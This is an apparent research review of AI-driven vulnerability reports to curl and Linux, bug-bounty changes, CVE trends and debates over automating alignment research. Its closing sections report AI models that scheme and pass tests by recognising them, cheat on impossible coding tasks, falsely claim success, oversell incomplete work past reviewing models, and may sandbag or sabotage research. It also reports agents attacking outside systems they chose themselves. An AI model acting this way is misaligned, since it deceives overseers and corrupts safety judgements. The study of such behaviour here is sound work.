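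Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, gave a lower figure for the bad period, about one AI-hallucinated report a week (LWN, *Quote of the week*, 2025). The two may have been describing different months, or Kroah-Hartman may have counted only reports that were entirely made up. Both figures are rough impressions, so the kernel has no equivalent of curl's confirmation rate.

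The kernel's newer problem is duplicate reports, which Tarreau says never used to happen and now arrive every day. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes his complaint that people spend all their time forwarding reports or replying that someone fixed the bug weeks ago. A precision figure that counts duplicates as correct leaves out the time spent on them.

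Many of the kernel reports do lead to fixes. The number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 by September, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). According to TechSpot (2026), the figures come from a slide by Kroah-Hartman that shows the average staying near 500 from version 6.9 to 6.19. Most of the new CVEs are low-priority flaws, often in old or obscure drivers. The count is good evidence that AI tools find real bugs in the kernel, but it can't measure the tools' precision, because rejected reports never become CVEs.

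Stenberg also asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon whether they were seeing more and better reports. People from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python, Django and Wireshark, said yes. Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had seen no change had less reason to answer.

### Incentives or better models

Curl's reports improved soon after it stopped paying for them, and the end of the bounty may be the reason. Without a reward, people have less reason to send in invented flaws, and the quiet February fits this explanation.

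But the loss of a reward can't explain why curl received more correct reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that by late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. If the confirmed share was about the same as in 2024, curl was confirming four to five times as many vulnerabilities. The CVE count supports this estimate. In *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Stenberg expected curl to publish more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

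Better models are a more likely cause of the improvement than the end of curl's bounty. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. These scores measure recall, so they don't show that false reports became rarer. The kernel's experience is better evidence, because the project had no bounty to end and its reports still changed from slop to mostly correct at about the same time as curl's.

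Incentives probably still matter. GitHub, which kept its bounty, wrote in May 2026 that it had seen a sharp increase in submissions with no real security impact, including reports without a proof of concept and theoretical attacks that did not survive scrutiny. A month earlier, Stenberg had declared that curl's slop problem was over. The comparison is loose, since GitHub was describing a whole year and its reports concern an online service, not a C program. But it suggests that better models don't stop people from sending poor reports when a reward is available, and curl's slop might have declined less if it had kept paying for reports.

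### Forty-five findings from the OSS Scanner

In late October 2026, curl maintainer Max Dymond enrolled the project in Anthropic's OSS Scanner. An automated email arrived on 5 November with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Stenberg posted the findings publicly as separate issues over several days to spread the work, and that the maintainers reached a first verdict on each.

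| Curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) described a real problem, a much higher share than in the reports curl usually gets. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs, and adding the 15–16% that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities in spring gives a little under 60%. The scanner was good at finding mistakes in the code but poor at deciding which were security problems. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

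Counting real problems, a developer could truthfully report a 91% success rate for this batch, while a maintainer could truthfully report 11%. By curl's ratings, none of the flaws was of medium severity or higher, because curl downgraded the only finding that Anthropic's analysis had rated MEDIUM. Anthropic's published rate of 94.2% also counts real problems.

The 11% rate also depends on when curl assessed the findings, because the project had recently raised its requirements for LOW severity and now treats more far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Accepting just two more of the 45 findings would have brought the rate to 15.6%, in line with the spring reports. The stricter standard could therefore account for the whole difference, although Stenberg doesn't estimate how many findings would have met the old one.

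Early counts of the same batch looked worse. On 9 November VulnCheck reported that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 findings published so far, accepted six as LOW and left nine undecided, and argued that this cast doubt on Anthropic's rate. But curl had rejected the 19 only as vulnerabilities, and a finding rejected on that basis could still be a bug. By the final count, 36 of the 40 findings that curl did not accept as vulnerabilities were real bugs. The number of accepted findings also fell from six to five, which suggests that the maintainers' first verdicts were not always final.

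The completely wrong finding deserves more weight than its share of the 45 findings suggests, though a precision score counts it the same as each of the three non-bugs. The scanner recommended replacing curl's correct code with an inferior version, which would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who ignored the three non-bugs would have lost only some time, but one who trusted the wrong finding and merged the change would have made curl less secure.

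### Smaller batches

Curl's other AI audits produced a similar mix. The Mythos scan in May reported five vulnerabilities, of which curl accepted one. It also listed about twenty bugs that it did not label as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. As with the OSS Scanner, the bug reports were more reliable than the classification of bugs as vulnerabilities.

In early June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week of examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably with OpenAI's models. The result was 22 issues. The curl project treated one as a vulnerability, and the rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

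Curl also confirmed few reports in an ordinary week. It received seven in the week before 11 April and confirmed one, according to *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. The confirmed shares are 20% for Mythos, 5% for Trail of Bits and 14% for that week, but they are not a sound basis for ranking the tools. One more confirmed finding would have doubled the Mythos share, and the Trail of Bits engineer may not have presented all 22 issues as vulnerabilities.

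Several AI tools had examined curl before Mythos did, and Stenberg points out that the first ones had more bugs to find, and easier ones. As maintainers fix flaws, fewer remain, so a later scan can have lower precision even if the tool is just as good. In a project that nobody has scanned, a higher share of the findings would probably be real vulnerabilities than in curl.

### What a correct report costs

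A correct report takes more steps to handle than a false one, which a maintainer can close after refuting it. Stenberg lists verifying the claim, assessing its importance, writing a patch, working out when the bug entered the code, understanding the vulnerability, writing a detailed public advisory, and discussing all this with the reporter and the rest of the security team. In May this work took up almost all of his working days.

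Stenberg normally works about 50 hours a week on curl but was working more than ever. Stenberg's wife raised concerns about the hours for the first time, and Stenberg worried about the rest of the team. Halfway through that release cycle, curl had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, and by 12 June it had eighteen. When the number of reports stays the same, better precision means more confirmed vulnerabilities for maintainers to handle.

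Stenberg wrote in April that very few reporters ever contribute a fix. The OSS Scanner supplied patches for several of its findings, and some were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Stenberg considers human reporters clearly better at keeping reports short. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the reported bugs still needed attention, and the maintainers had not started on 23 other findings that the scanner had labelled as ordinary bugs.

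Much of this effort may bring users little benefit. People usually report a bug because it interfered with something they were doing, whereas AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into. Stenberg may withdraw curl from the OSS Scanner if its findings remain so trivial. But Anthropic had reported the HIGH-severity upload flaw in September, and attackers can search the code for others like it. Finding one flaw like that could justify a lot of time spent on minor ones, so the average severity of a scanner's findings is a poor measure of its value.

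### Changes to bounties and intake rules

The shortage of time for fixes has also affected the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws found in many projects. HackerOne paused new submissions to it in spring 2026. Software companies fund the programme, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it for finding flaws and 20% for work on fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI was speeding up discovery and changing the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. HackerOne was concerned about the number of flaws people were finding, rather than the invented flaws that had led curl to stop paying.

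Other organisations kept their programmes open but changed what they would accept. GitHub now requires a working proof of concept that shows real security impact, and asks people to check AI-assisted findings before sending them. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* adds that GitHub will close reports in categories it has already excluded, which may damage the sender's HackerOne reputation score.

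Requiring a reproducer should stop many invented flaws, but it doesn't ensure that a finding is a vulnerability. The OSS Scanner findings came with reproducers, and curl still decided that 40 of the 45 were not vulnerabilities. Publishing a list of what a project excludes could also help, if the sender's tool applies it. Three of the five vulnerabilities listed in the Mythos report were behaviour that curl had already documented.

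Rules about AI use are less promising. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) notes that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March. At curl, such a ban would have shut out nearly every report that spring, including most of the correct ones. Curl's maintainers would also learn very little from requiring people to disclose AI use, since almost everyone uses it, and Stenberg doesn't care which model a reporter used. HackerOne instead holds researchers responsible for whatever they submit, regardless of who or what drafted it. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne writes that many researchers improved their reports once they understood the burden on the recipients, but it gives no figures for this and has a commercial interest in promoting its platform.

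Reputation limits use a reporter's record to decide who may submit. Before publishing *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the Node.js project, which maintains a widely used JavaScript runtime, announced that it would require a minimum HackerOne "Signal", a score based on past reports. This keeps out throwaway accounts, but it can also keep out a newcomer who has found a serious flaw. Treating all reporters alike can in turn discourage established researchers. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, complained that organisations now take far longer to review good reports, and no longer expects to send original research to programmes that can't tell an established researcher from an unknown one.

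Stenberg would also like a reporting system to offer rate limits and a minimum account age. A rate limit would slow down one person sending dozens of reports, but it would do little for the Linux kernel, where many people each report the same bug. Curl is instead trying to share the work by handling less severe reports in public, where anyone can comment on an assessment, propose a fix or review an advisory.

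Senders can also do more of the checking themselves. In one pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). That is about 16 reports per project, which a small team might be able to handle.

Curl's most drastic measure was to accept no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In a post on the page *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected, and no emergency came up. Stenberg recalled only one person sending a report anyway. Stenberg's other security teams saw no real slowdown that month, so the relief came from the pause rather than a general drop in reports. The risk was that a serious report would have to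 wait. Tong reported the upload flaw to curl on 15 September, but if Tong had found it at the start of July, curl would not have accepted the report until August.

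## Surveys of published claims and public vulnerability records

Curl's figures cover one project, and Anthropic's dashboard covers one company's findings. In *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared claims from across the field by rating published results on common scales. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland, then searched public records for the effects that people expect AI vulnerability research to have.

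### How the survey rates a claim

The survey assigns a separate autonomy level to each of four tasks: discovering vulnerabilities, validating candidates, writing patches and checking patches. The level depends on how much of the task a human still does, as in the standard levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing |
| A1 | Advises a human, who performs every action |
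| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a human sets |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a human prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without human intervention |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works on many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures |

A human who only checks the finished results doesn't lower the level, so results from an A4 system may still need checking.

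The correctness category depends on precision, not recall, as judged by the recipient, who may be the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer. At C0, most results are wrong, and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1, most are right. At C2, results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published an expert rate. At C3, results are as precise as at C2, but on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

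The evidence grade is E1 for a developer's own report, E2 for a report with details that outsiders can check (such as named targets), and E3 for independent confirmation. An E2 report can still come from the developer.

Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is rated A4·C3 for discovery, with E3 evidence. It searched the code it was given without human help, and some of that code had been through years of audits. The rating rests partly on the outside firms' 90.6% confirmation rate from May, but it depends on which recipient judges the findings. Curl confirmed one of the five findings in its Mythos report as a vulnerability, which would by itself give a rating of C0. Five findings are too few to rate a system, but they are a reason not to treat C3 as predicting what a particular project will accept.

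### What the systems have achieved

These are the highest ratings for which Lbath and colleagues had found direct evidence on real software by 7 November 2026. Open-weight models are models that anyone can download.

| Task | Systems for selected partners | Systems open to anyone | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | A4·C3 | A4·C2 | A4·C2 |
| Validate | A4·C3 | A4·C2 | A4·C2 |
| Write a patch | A4·C2 | A4·C1 | A2·C2 |
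| Check a patch | A4·C2 | A4·C1 | A3·C1 |

The evidence is best for discovery and validation. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro produced reports on one company's code, and 94.5% of them proved true. Some agents inside AI laboratories have reached A5, though only at C1 and without anyone asking them to. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems that they had chosen themselves.

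The evidence on patches is thinner. The C2 ratings for writing and checking patches come from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for partners in which 0.53% of fixes were later rolled back. The rollback rate is a weak measure of correctness because people roll back a patch when it breaks something, but may never notice one that leaves the flaw open. Automatic tests can also miss such patches, as they did in the follow-up to DARPA's competition.

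Excluding results that rest only on developers' own reports changes little for discovery and validation, which reach A4 in August 2025 instead of June. The June result came from XBOW, whose agent had 886 closed reports on HackerOne, 72% of which were judged genuine. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the 72% measures the combined performance of the agent and the staff.

The rating for patch checking depends much more on such reports. It reached A4 in October 2025, when Google and AISLE each described agents that tested their own patches. Excluding E1 evidence moves that date to September 2026 and lowers the rating for systems available to anyone to A3.

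All these ratings record the best published result, which may be far from typical. Developers also have more reason to publish good results than bad ones. The share of reports that recipients confirmed ranges from about 5% at curl in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL. So a maintainer can't infer from a C2 rating that the next AI report is probably right.

### A survey built by agents

Agents did much of the work for the survey. They helped gather 53,057 sources, and a language model running on the researchers' own machines ranked the relevant ones. Claude agents then read the 1,100 most promising in full and supported each value they recorded with a quotation. A script found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources, so almost none were invented, but the agents could still have misread some of them.

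Two separate runs scored each of the 16 combinations of task and access level and agreed in 83% of comparisons on whether a system had reached a given level. One agent then proposed higher ratings and another proposed lower ones. A third reviewed these proposals without seeing which agent had made each one, accepting 34 and rejecting 30. The scoring and reviewing agents were all Claude models, so they may share errors, and they rated Anthropic's systems along with its competitors'.

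The main safeguard was human review by two of the authors. They first scored the 16 combinations themselves and agreed with the agents on only 10 (63%). They then spelled out their rules, the agents rescored everything, and the two authors checked each dated rating against its sources. This time they agreed with the agents on 15 of the 16 combinations and on 107 of the 119 dated ratings they kept. Clearer rules probably explain part of the improvement, but a reviewer who starts from a proposed score may also be more inclined to accept it.

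The final map has 128 steps, and the survey's conclusions rely on the 85 with direct evidence from real software. The review is good evidence that most of these steps match their sources, but weaker evidence that the map is complete. Before the review, a further search through 20,631 sources had added 55 steps and revised 18 others, usually downwards, so the first search had missed many results and overrated some systems.

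### What changed in the public records

Lbath and colleagues also analysed 304,028 CVE records published since 2018. These records can show whether the number and severity of published flaws have changed but, like the Linux kernel's CVE counts, can't show how often AI reports are false.

Organisations published 89,749 CVEs from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The increase covered every type of flaw, although six issuers accounted for two thirds of it. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, one of the six, had deliberately begun issuing more CVEs. Some of the growth may therefore come from better cataloguing. The share of flaws rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

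The time to fix a flaw hardly changed. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, the median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure is based on only 28 cases. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the result mainly suggests that AI reports have not yet delayed fixes for other people's findings. Chrome took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws when the report named an AI system, less than it took for other outside reports.

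These medians exclude unfixed flaws, which make up most of those in large batches of AI reports. The survey separates two groups that Anthropic's overall patch count combines. Maintainers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 reports that an outside firm had reviewed (25%), but only 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly (5%). The gap fits the view that checking reports first helps, although the two groups may also differ in age and severity. Maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 reports (94%) from Google's Big Sleep, which sends far fewer.

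Low fix rates for large batches of reports are not new. Syzbot, an automated system that reported bugs to Linux developers before language models could find such bugs, had only 26% of its reports fixed within 90 days.

The time to attack did not change noticeably either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Among those it listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Garrity reports that VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes flaws that had been public for years, so a larger supply of new flaws could lower it even if attackers were no faster.

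### How much of the increase came from AI

Of the 2026 records, 2,290 (about 2.6%) list an AI system or its operator as the finder, roughly 2,000 more than in 2025. The total number of records rose by about 50,000, so credited AI findings account for about 4% of the increase.

The true share is probably much higher, because 57% of the 2026 records name no finder. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) added credits from vendors' advisories and other sources and identified a finder for 73% of the CVEs published since January 2024. Even then, only 14 of the 41,299 credited finders were AI systems. People often take the credit for work they did with a model. Naveen Sunkavally, who reported a flaw in the message server ActiveMQ, described the discovery as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human" (quoted in *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity, 2026). Credits can also overstate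 AI's role, since a record that credits an AI company may describe a flaw that its staff found largely by hand.

Mosk avoids the problem by comparing companies by their access to Mythos. Large US companies with early access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms exclude. This is better evidence of AI's effect than the credits, but Anthropic chose which companies got early access, and those companies may also have assigned more people to the search.

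### What exploitation can measure

Garrity combined a list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a list of AI discoveries from a Berkeley research initiative. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities on the two lists, attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) by mid-2026. The rate for vulnerabilities in general was 1.4%, so Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

The two rates measure slightly different things. The general rate divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited by the number of CVEs published in the same half-year, but VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that about 30% of those exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. Mosk's data allow a closer comparison, because they show that attackers exploited about 1% of all CVEs within three months of publication. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-found flaws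 could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, so it could be moderately lower or higher than the rate for all CVEs. The count may also rise because, as CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes, the main AI search programmes started only in April and May, and evidence of an attack often appears months after a flaw becomes public.

Exploitation measures how important a flaw is to attackers, but it is a very poor test of whether a finding is true. An attack proves that a flaw is real, but attackers ignore most real flaws because the software is rare, the attack is difficult or an easier route exists. The 1,061 vulnerabilities had also become CVEs before Garrity counted them, so most false reports had already dropped out. The 1.3% exploitation rate therefore can't be used to estimate precision or to conclude that the other 98.7% were false or harmless.

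A low exploitation rate can be a sign of success if defenders find and fix flaws before attackers discover them. Mosk found that the share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds at the companies with Mythos access, relative to the Chinese companies. The fall came mainly from flaws that attackers were already using when the flaws became public. Relative to other large companies outside China, the number of exploited flaws at the companies with Mythos access did not change, so the share fell because they disclosed more flaws that nobody had attacked.

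The number of attacks can also grow while the rate stays low. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. One was a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI agent had found on its own. Attackers were using it within four days of disclosure.

### Evidence for the proposed remedies

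Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 measures against a surge of AI-found flaws. A strong grade requires a confirmed improvement in security in real use, and a moderate grade requires any measured result on real software. Both require at least one source other than the seller. All other evidence is graded weak.

| Grade | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strong | Memory-safe programming languages |
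| Moderate | Removing exposed code; scanning one's own code; AI patches with human review; automatic updates of dependencies; updates by default; dividing software into isolated parts |
| Weak | AI-assisted formal proofs; requiring proof with each report; automatic patch checking; strict limits on access; isolating systems that cannot be patched; running independently written versions; AI intrusion detection; restricting access to models |

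The one strong grade is based largely on Android, where memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 as developers wrote new code in safer languages. Most measures built on language models have results only from vendors or benchmarks. The main exception is AI-written patches with human review, and in one programme maintainers merged 69% of them.

A weak grade often means that nobody has measured the effect. Two bounty programmes now require proof with each report, but neither has published a comparison of its reports before and after the change. Agarwal's nonexistent OpenSSL flaw shows that a test was useful in one case, but not how much a whole programme would gain from requiring proof. The evidence for automatic patch checking is slightly stronger. On one benchmark, a model's verdicts matched a careful human reading 85% of the time. None of the studies behind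 the 15 grades tested a measure against attackers who used AI.

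## Arguments about handing safety research to AI agents

A maintainer who doubts a crash report can run the reproducer, but there is no equivalent test for a finding that a new model is safe. That finding is about how the model would act if it had a real chance to do serious harm, and giving it that chance would be too dangerous. Researchers therefore study proxies, which are measurable things they hope are related to the property they care about. They may test whether the model is honest in an invented scenario, look for signs of deception in its internal activations, or train a weaker model to misbehave and see whether their methods detect it. Repeating a proxy study can confirm its result, but researchers must still judge whether a model that told the truth in 10,000 test conversations would also be honest while running a company's servers.

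AI companies expect agents to take over more safety research. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, current models can already, with some human supervision, write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results. People disagree about how much more of the research to hand over, and they rely more on argument than on measurement.

### How research can mislead without sabotage

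*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a plan for automating safety research in stages. It assumes that people have confirmed that the first research agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. These agents and human researchers then gather evidence about the next, more capable generation. If the evidence is good enough, the new agents join the research on the generation after that, and humans do a smaller share of the work each time.

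Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could show a low risk and be badly wrong even if no agent was scheming. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. An agent could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, though in that case the researchers would at least know they had failed.

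The argument starts from safety research's reliance on proxies. A developer who wants a model to write better code can measure its performance, change the training and measure again. Safety researchers can't measure what they care about this way, so they have to infer it.

That inference is a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define what makes it show one. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human judgement is systematically flawed, so a reviewer's approval is poor evidence that the work is right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in despite a lack of evidence.

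Tasks that look clear-cut also involve fuzzy judgements. An agent that red-teams a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret the model's actions and how to present the results. Agents may later invent the metrics too, and a flaw in a metric would affect every study that used it.

Someone also has to combine the studies into one assessment. The studies' uncertainties are correlated because they may use the same methods, the agents share weights and training data, and the human reviewers share biases. An assessment that ignores this correlation can be far too confident even if every study is correct.

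Finally, mistakes in safety research may cause harm before researchers can correct them. Belief in the aether harmed nobody before experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon it, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

### Five studies with one shared assumption

An example with invented numbers shows how correct studies can together lead to a wrong assessment. Suppose 200 of 1,000 possible models are scheming, and five studies each test every model. Safe models pass every test. All five assume a model can't tell when it is being tested.

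The assumption is wrong for 20 of the 200 scheming models, which recognise every test and behave well, so they pass. Each of the other 180 has a 30% chance of passing any one test, regardless of its results on other tests. On average, 74 of the 200 scheming models (20 + 54), or 37%, pass a single test, and each study could report that figure correctly.

All 20 models that recognise the tests will pass all five studies. An assessor who treats the studies as independent will expect only 1.4 scheming models among the about 801 that pass, having calculated that a scheming model has a 0.37⁵, or 0.7%, chance of passing all five.

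| Evidence | Scheming models that pass everything | Share of passing models that are scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Five studies, wrongly treated as independent | 1.4 | 0.17% |
| Five studies, with the shared flaw counted | 20.4 | 2.5% |
| 100 studies with the same flaw | 20 | 2.4% |
| Five studies plus one without the flaw | 6.1 | 0.8% |

The true risk is about 14 times the assessor's estimate. Another 95 studies that share the same assumption would barely reduce it. One study that didn't depend on that assumption would cut the risk by more than two thirds, even if 30% of scheming models would pass it. The assessor can correct the estimate only after noticing the shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some correlations will be unknown, and that others may appear suddenly when a new model gains an ability that earlier studies had ruled out.

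### Are AI errors harder to spot?

Human research has all these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think that automation makes them worse. One is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.

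Agents also have more in common with each other than human researchers do, since many may be copies running on the same weights, and even models from different companies make correlated errors. They can produce so many studies that reviewers have to hurry and the number of hidden dependencies between studies grows. Eventually, their arguments may rely on concepts that people can't understand.

The evidence for these reasons is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that agents can produce work that only looks successful. But the developers caught the cheating, so the figures can't show that such errors are hard to spot. The rates may also be much lower on ordinary tasks. Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment comparing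 how often reviewers miss AI errors and human errors.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a reason to doubt that the problem exists yet. It argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing their work directly, although they may need another model's help with long records. This is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer can understand every step of an experiment and still misjudge what it implies about a more capable model.

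The argument also assumes that the errors are systematic. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Says AI Is Too Stupid to Be Dangerous. Critics Disagree* (2026) describes a paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, which found that models' errors became more random as tasks got harder and reasoning got longer. Repeating a study would expose many random errors, and these would be less likely than systematic errors to push every study towards the same wrong conclusion. But review can turn random errors into systematic ones. If reviewers catch coding mistakes and miss doubtful assumptions, the errors left in the studies they approve will mostly be doubtful assumptions, however varied the original errors were.

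### Starting with research that experiments can check

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number. Work in sciences such as biology and physics takes more interpretation, but people can check it with experiments and mathematics, and they have a good record of judging it. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much forecasting, people can only think and argue about a claim, and disagreements can last indefinitely.

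A lot of alignment research is experimental. For instance, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in other ways too, and others can repeat that experiment. Carlsmith proposes first automating this kind of research, along with work that people can check by formal proof, and then using AI agents to run huge numbers of experiments on how to check the rest of alignment research.

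In one such experiment, researchers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the model's help. If a method of questioning the model led them to the right answers, it might also help people judge research that nobody can check directly. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether hearing two AIs debate the arguments helps those people find the mistakes.

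Carlsmith also wants researchers to study the agents themselves, because a convincing result is good evidence only if the agent would have had trouble producing it were it false. Researchers could train an agent on easy problems, test it on harder ones that they can still grade, and use the results to predict its behaviour on problems too hard to grade.

This plan depends on experimental alignment research being about as easy to evaluate as other experimental science. But a repeatable result can still measure something other than what the researchers think. Carlsmith replies that competing interpretations usually make different predictions, which further experiments can test. That works for many questions, but not for the question of how a model would act in a situation too dangerous to create.

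Carlsmith is also "cautiously optimistic" that building the first agent as good as top human researchers will not take major conceptual advances, but acknowledges that the safety case for that agent would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in this task. The two positions are closer than they look, because people might manage the task for one agent of roughly human ability without much AI help, as Carlsmith hopes, and still fail at it several generations of agents later.

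The plan also works only if methods for checking results on problems with known answers carry over to problems whose answers are unknown. Omissions are especially hard to check. A person can look into a missing assumption that an agent points out, but a report that nothing is missing gives them nothing specific to check. Similarly, a scan that finds no flaws in a program leaves the scanner's recall unknown.

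### Is poor work a greater danger than sabotage?

Some researchers think that plausible but poor work, often called slop, is a greater danger than deliberate sabotage. According to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, John Wentworth argues that disaster would typically result from slop rather than scheming. A company could adopt a convincing but flawed safety method, rely on it for a much more powerful model, and discover the flaw too late.

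In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that the models Greenblatt used, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often oversold incomplete work, especially on large tasks that were hard to check. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could get better reviews than runs that had achieved more.

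This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt notes that the problems were probably more common because the agents had unusually hard tasks and worked autonomously for long periods. Greenblatt attributes the problems to training that rewards apparent success, not to a plan to sabotage research. In the terms used for vulnerability reports, they are closer to reward hacking than to honest error or deliberate deception.

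Wei Dai suggests that honest error may be a more serious problem than exaggerating or stopping early because it is harder to see. Users notice when an agent does either of those things, even on fairly easy tasks, so developers know they have something to fix. An agent that tries hard but isn't good enough at alignment research could produce wrong solutions that look right both to people and to itself.

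One reply is that companies have commercial reasons to fix poor work, since their customers want accurate reports and their own researchers rely on the same models. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. These estimates are for tasks like Greenblatt's own. Greenblatt thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. Commercial pressure may therefore help least with the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

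Another reply is that people will learn to distrust AI research and give each study less weight, so the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. But a fixed discount for each study doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. If the assessor in the example cautiously assumes that 60% of scheming models would pass each test, instead of 37%, the estimated risk after five studies is 1.9%, close to the true 2.5%. After twenty studies, the estimate falls to about 0.001%, while the true risk stays above 2.4%. An assessor has to discount the whole group of studies for their shared assumptions, and this matters more as agents produce more studies.

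Sabotage is a separate danger because it requires stronger checks. Carlsmith compares checking for it to reviewing an employee's code. A review that catches innocent bugs may miss ones the employee hid on purpose. An agent could also sandbag by withholding good ideas. Poor work is clearly more common than sabotage in the evidence so far, but sabotage could still be more dangerous, since a saboteur can choose the errors that do the most harm.

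### Training agents to make better judgements

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must become reliable at fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and that training them directly on human approval won't achieve this. They consider two alternatives to such training.

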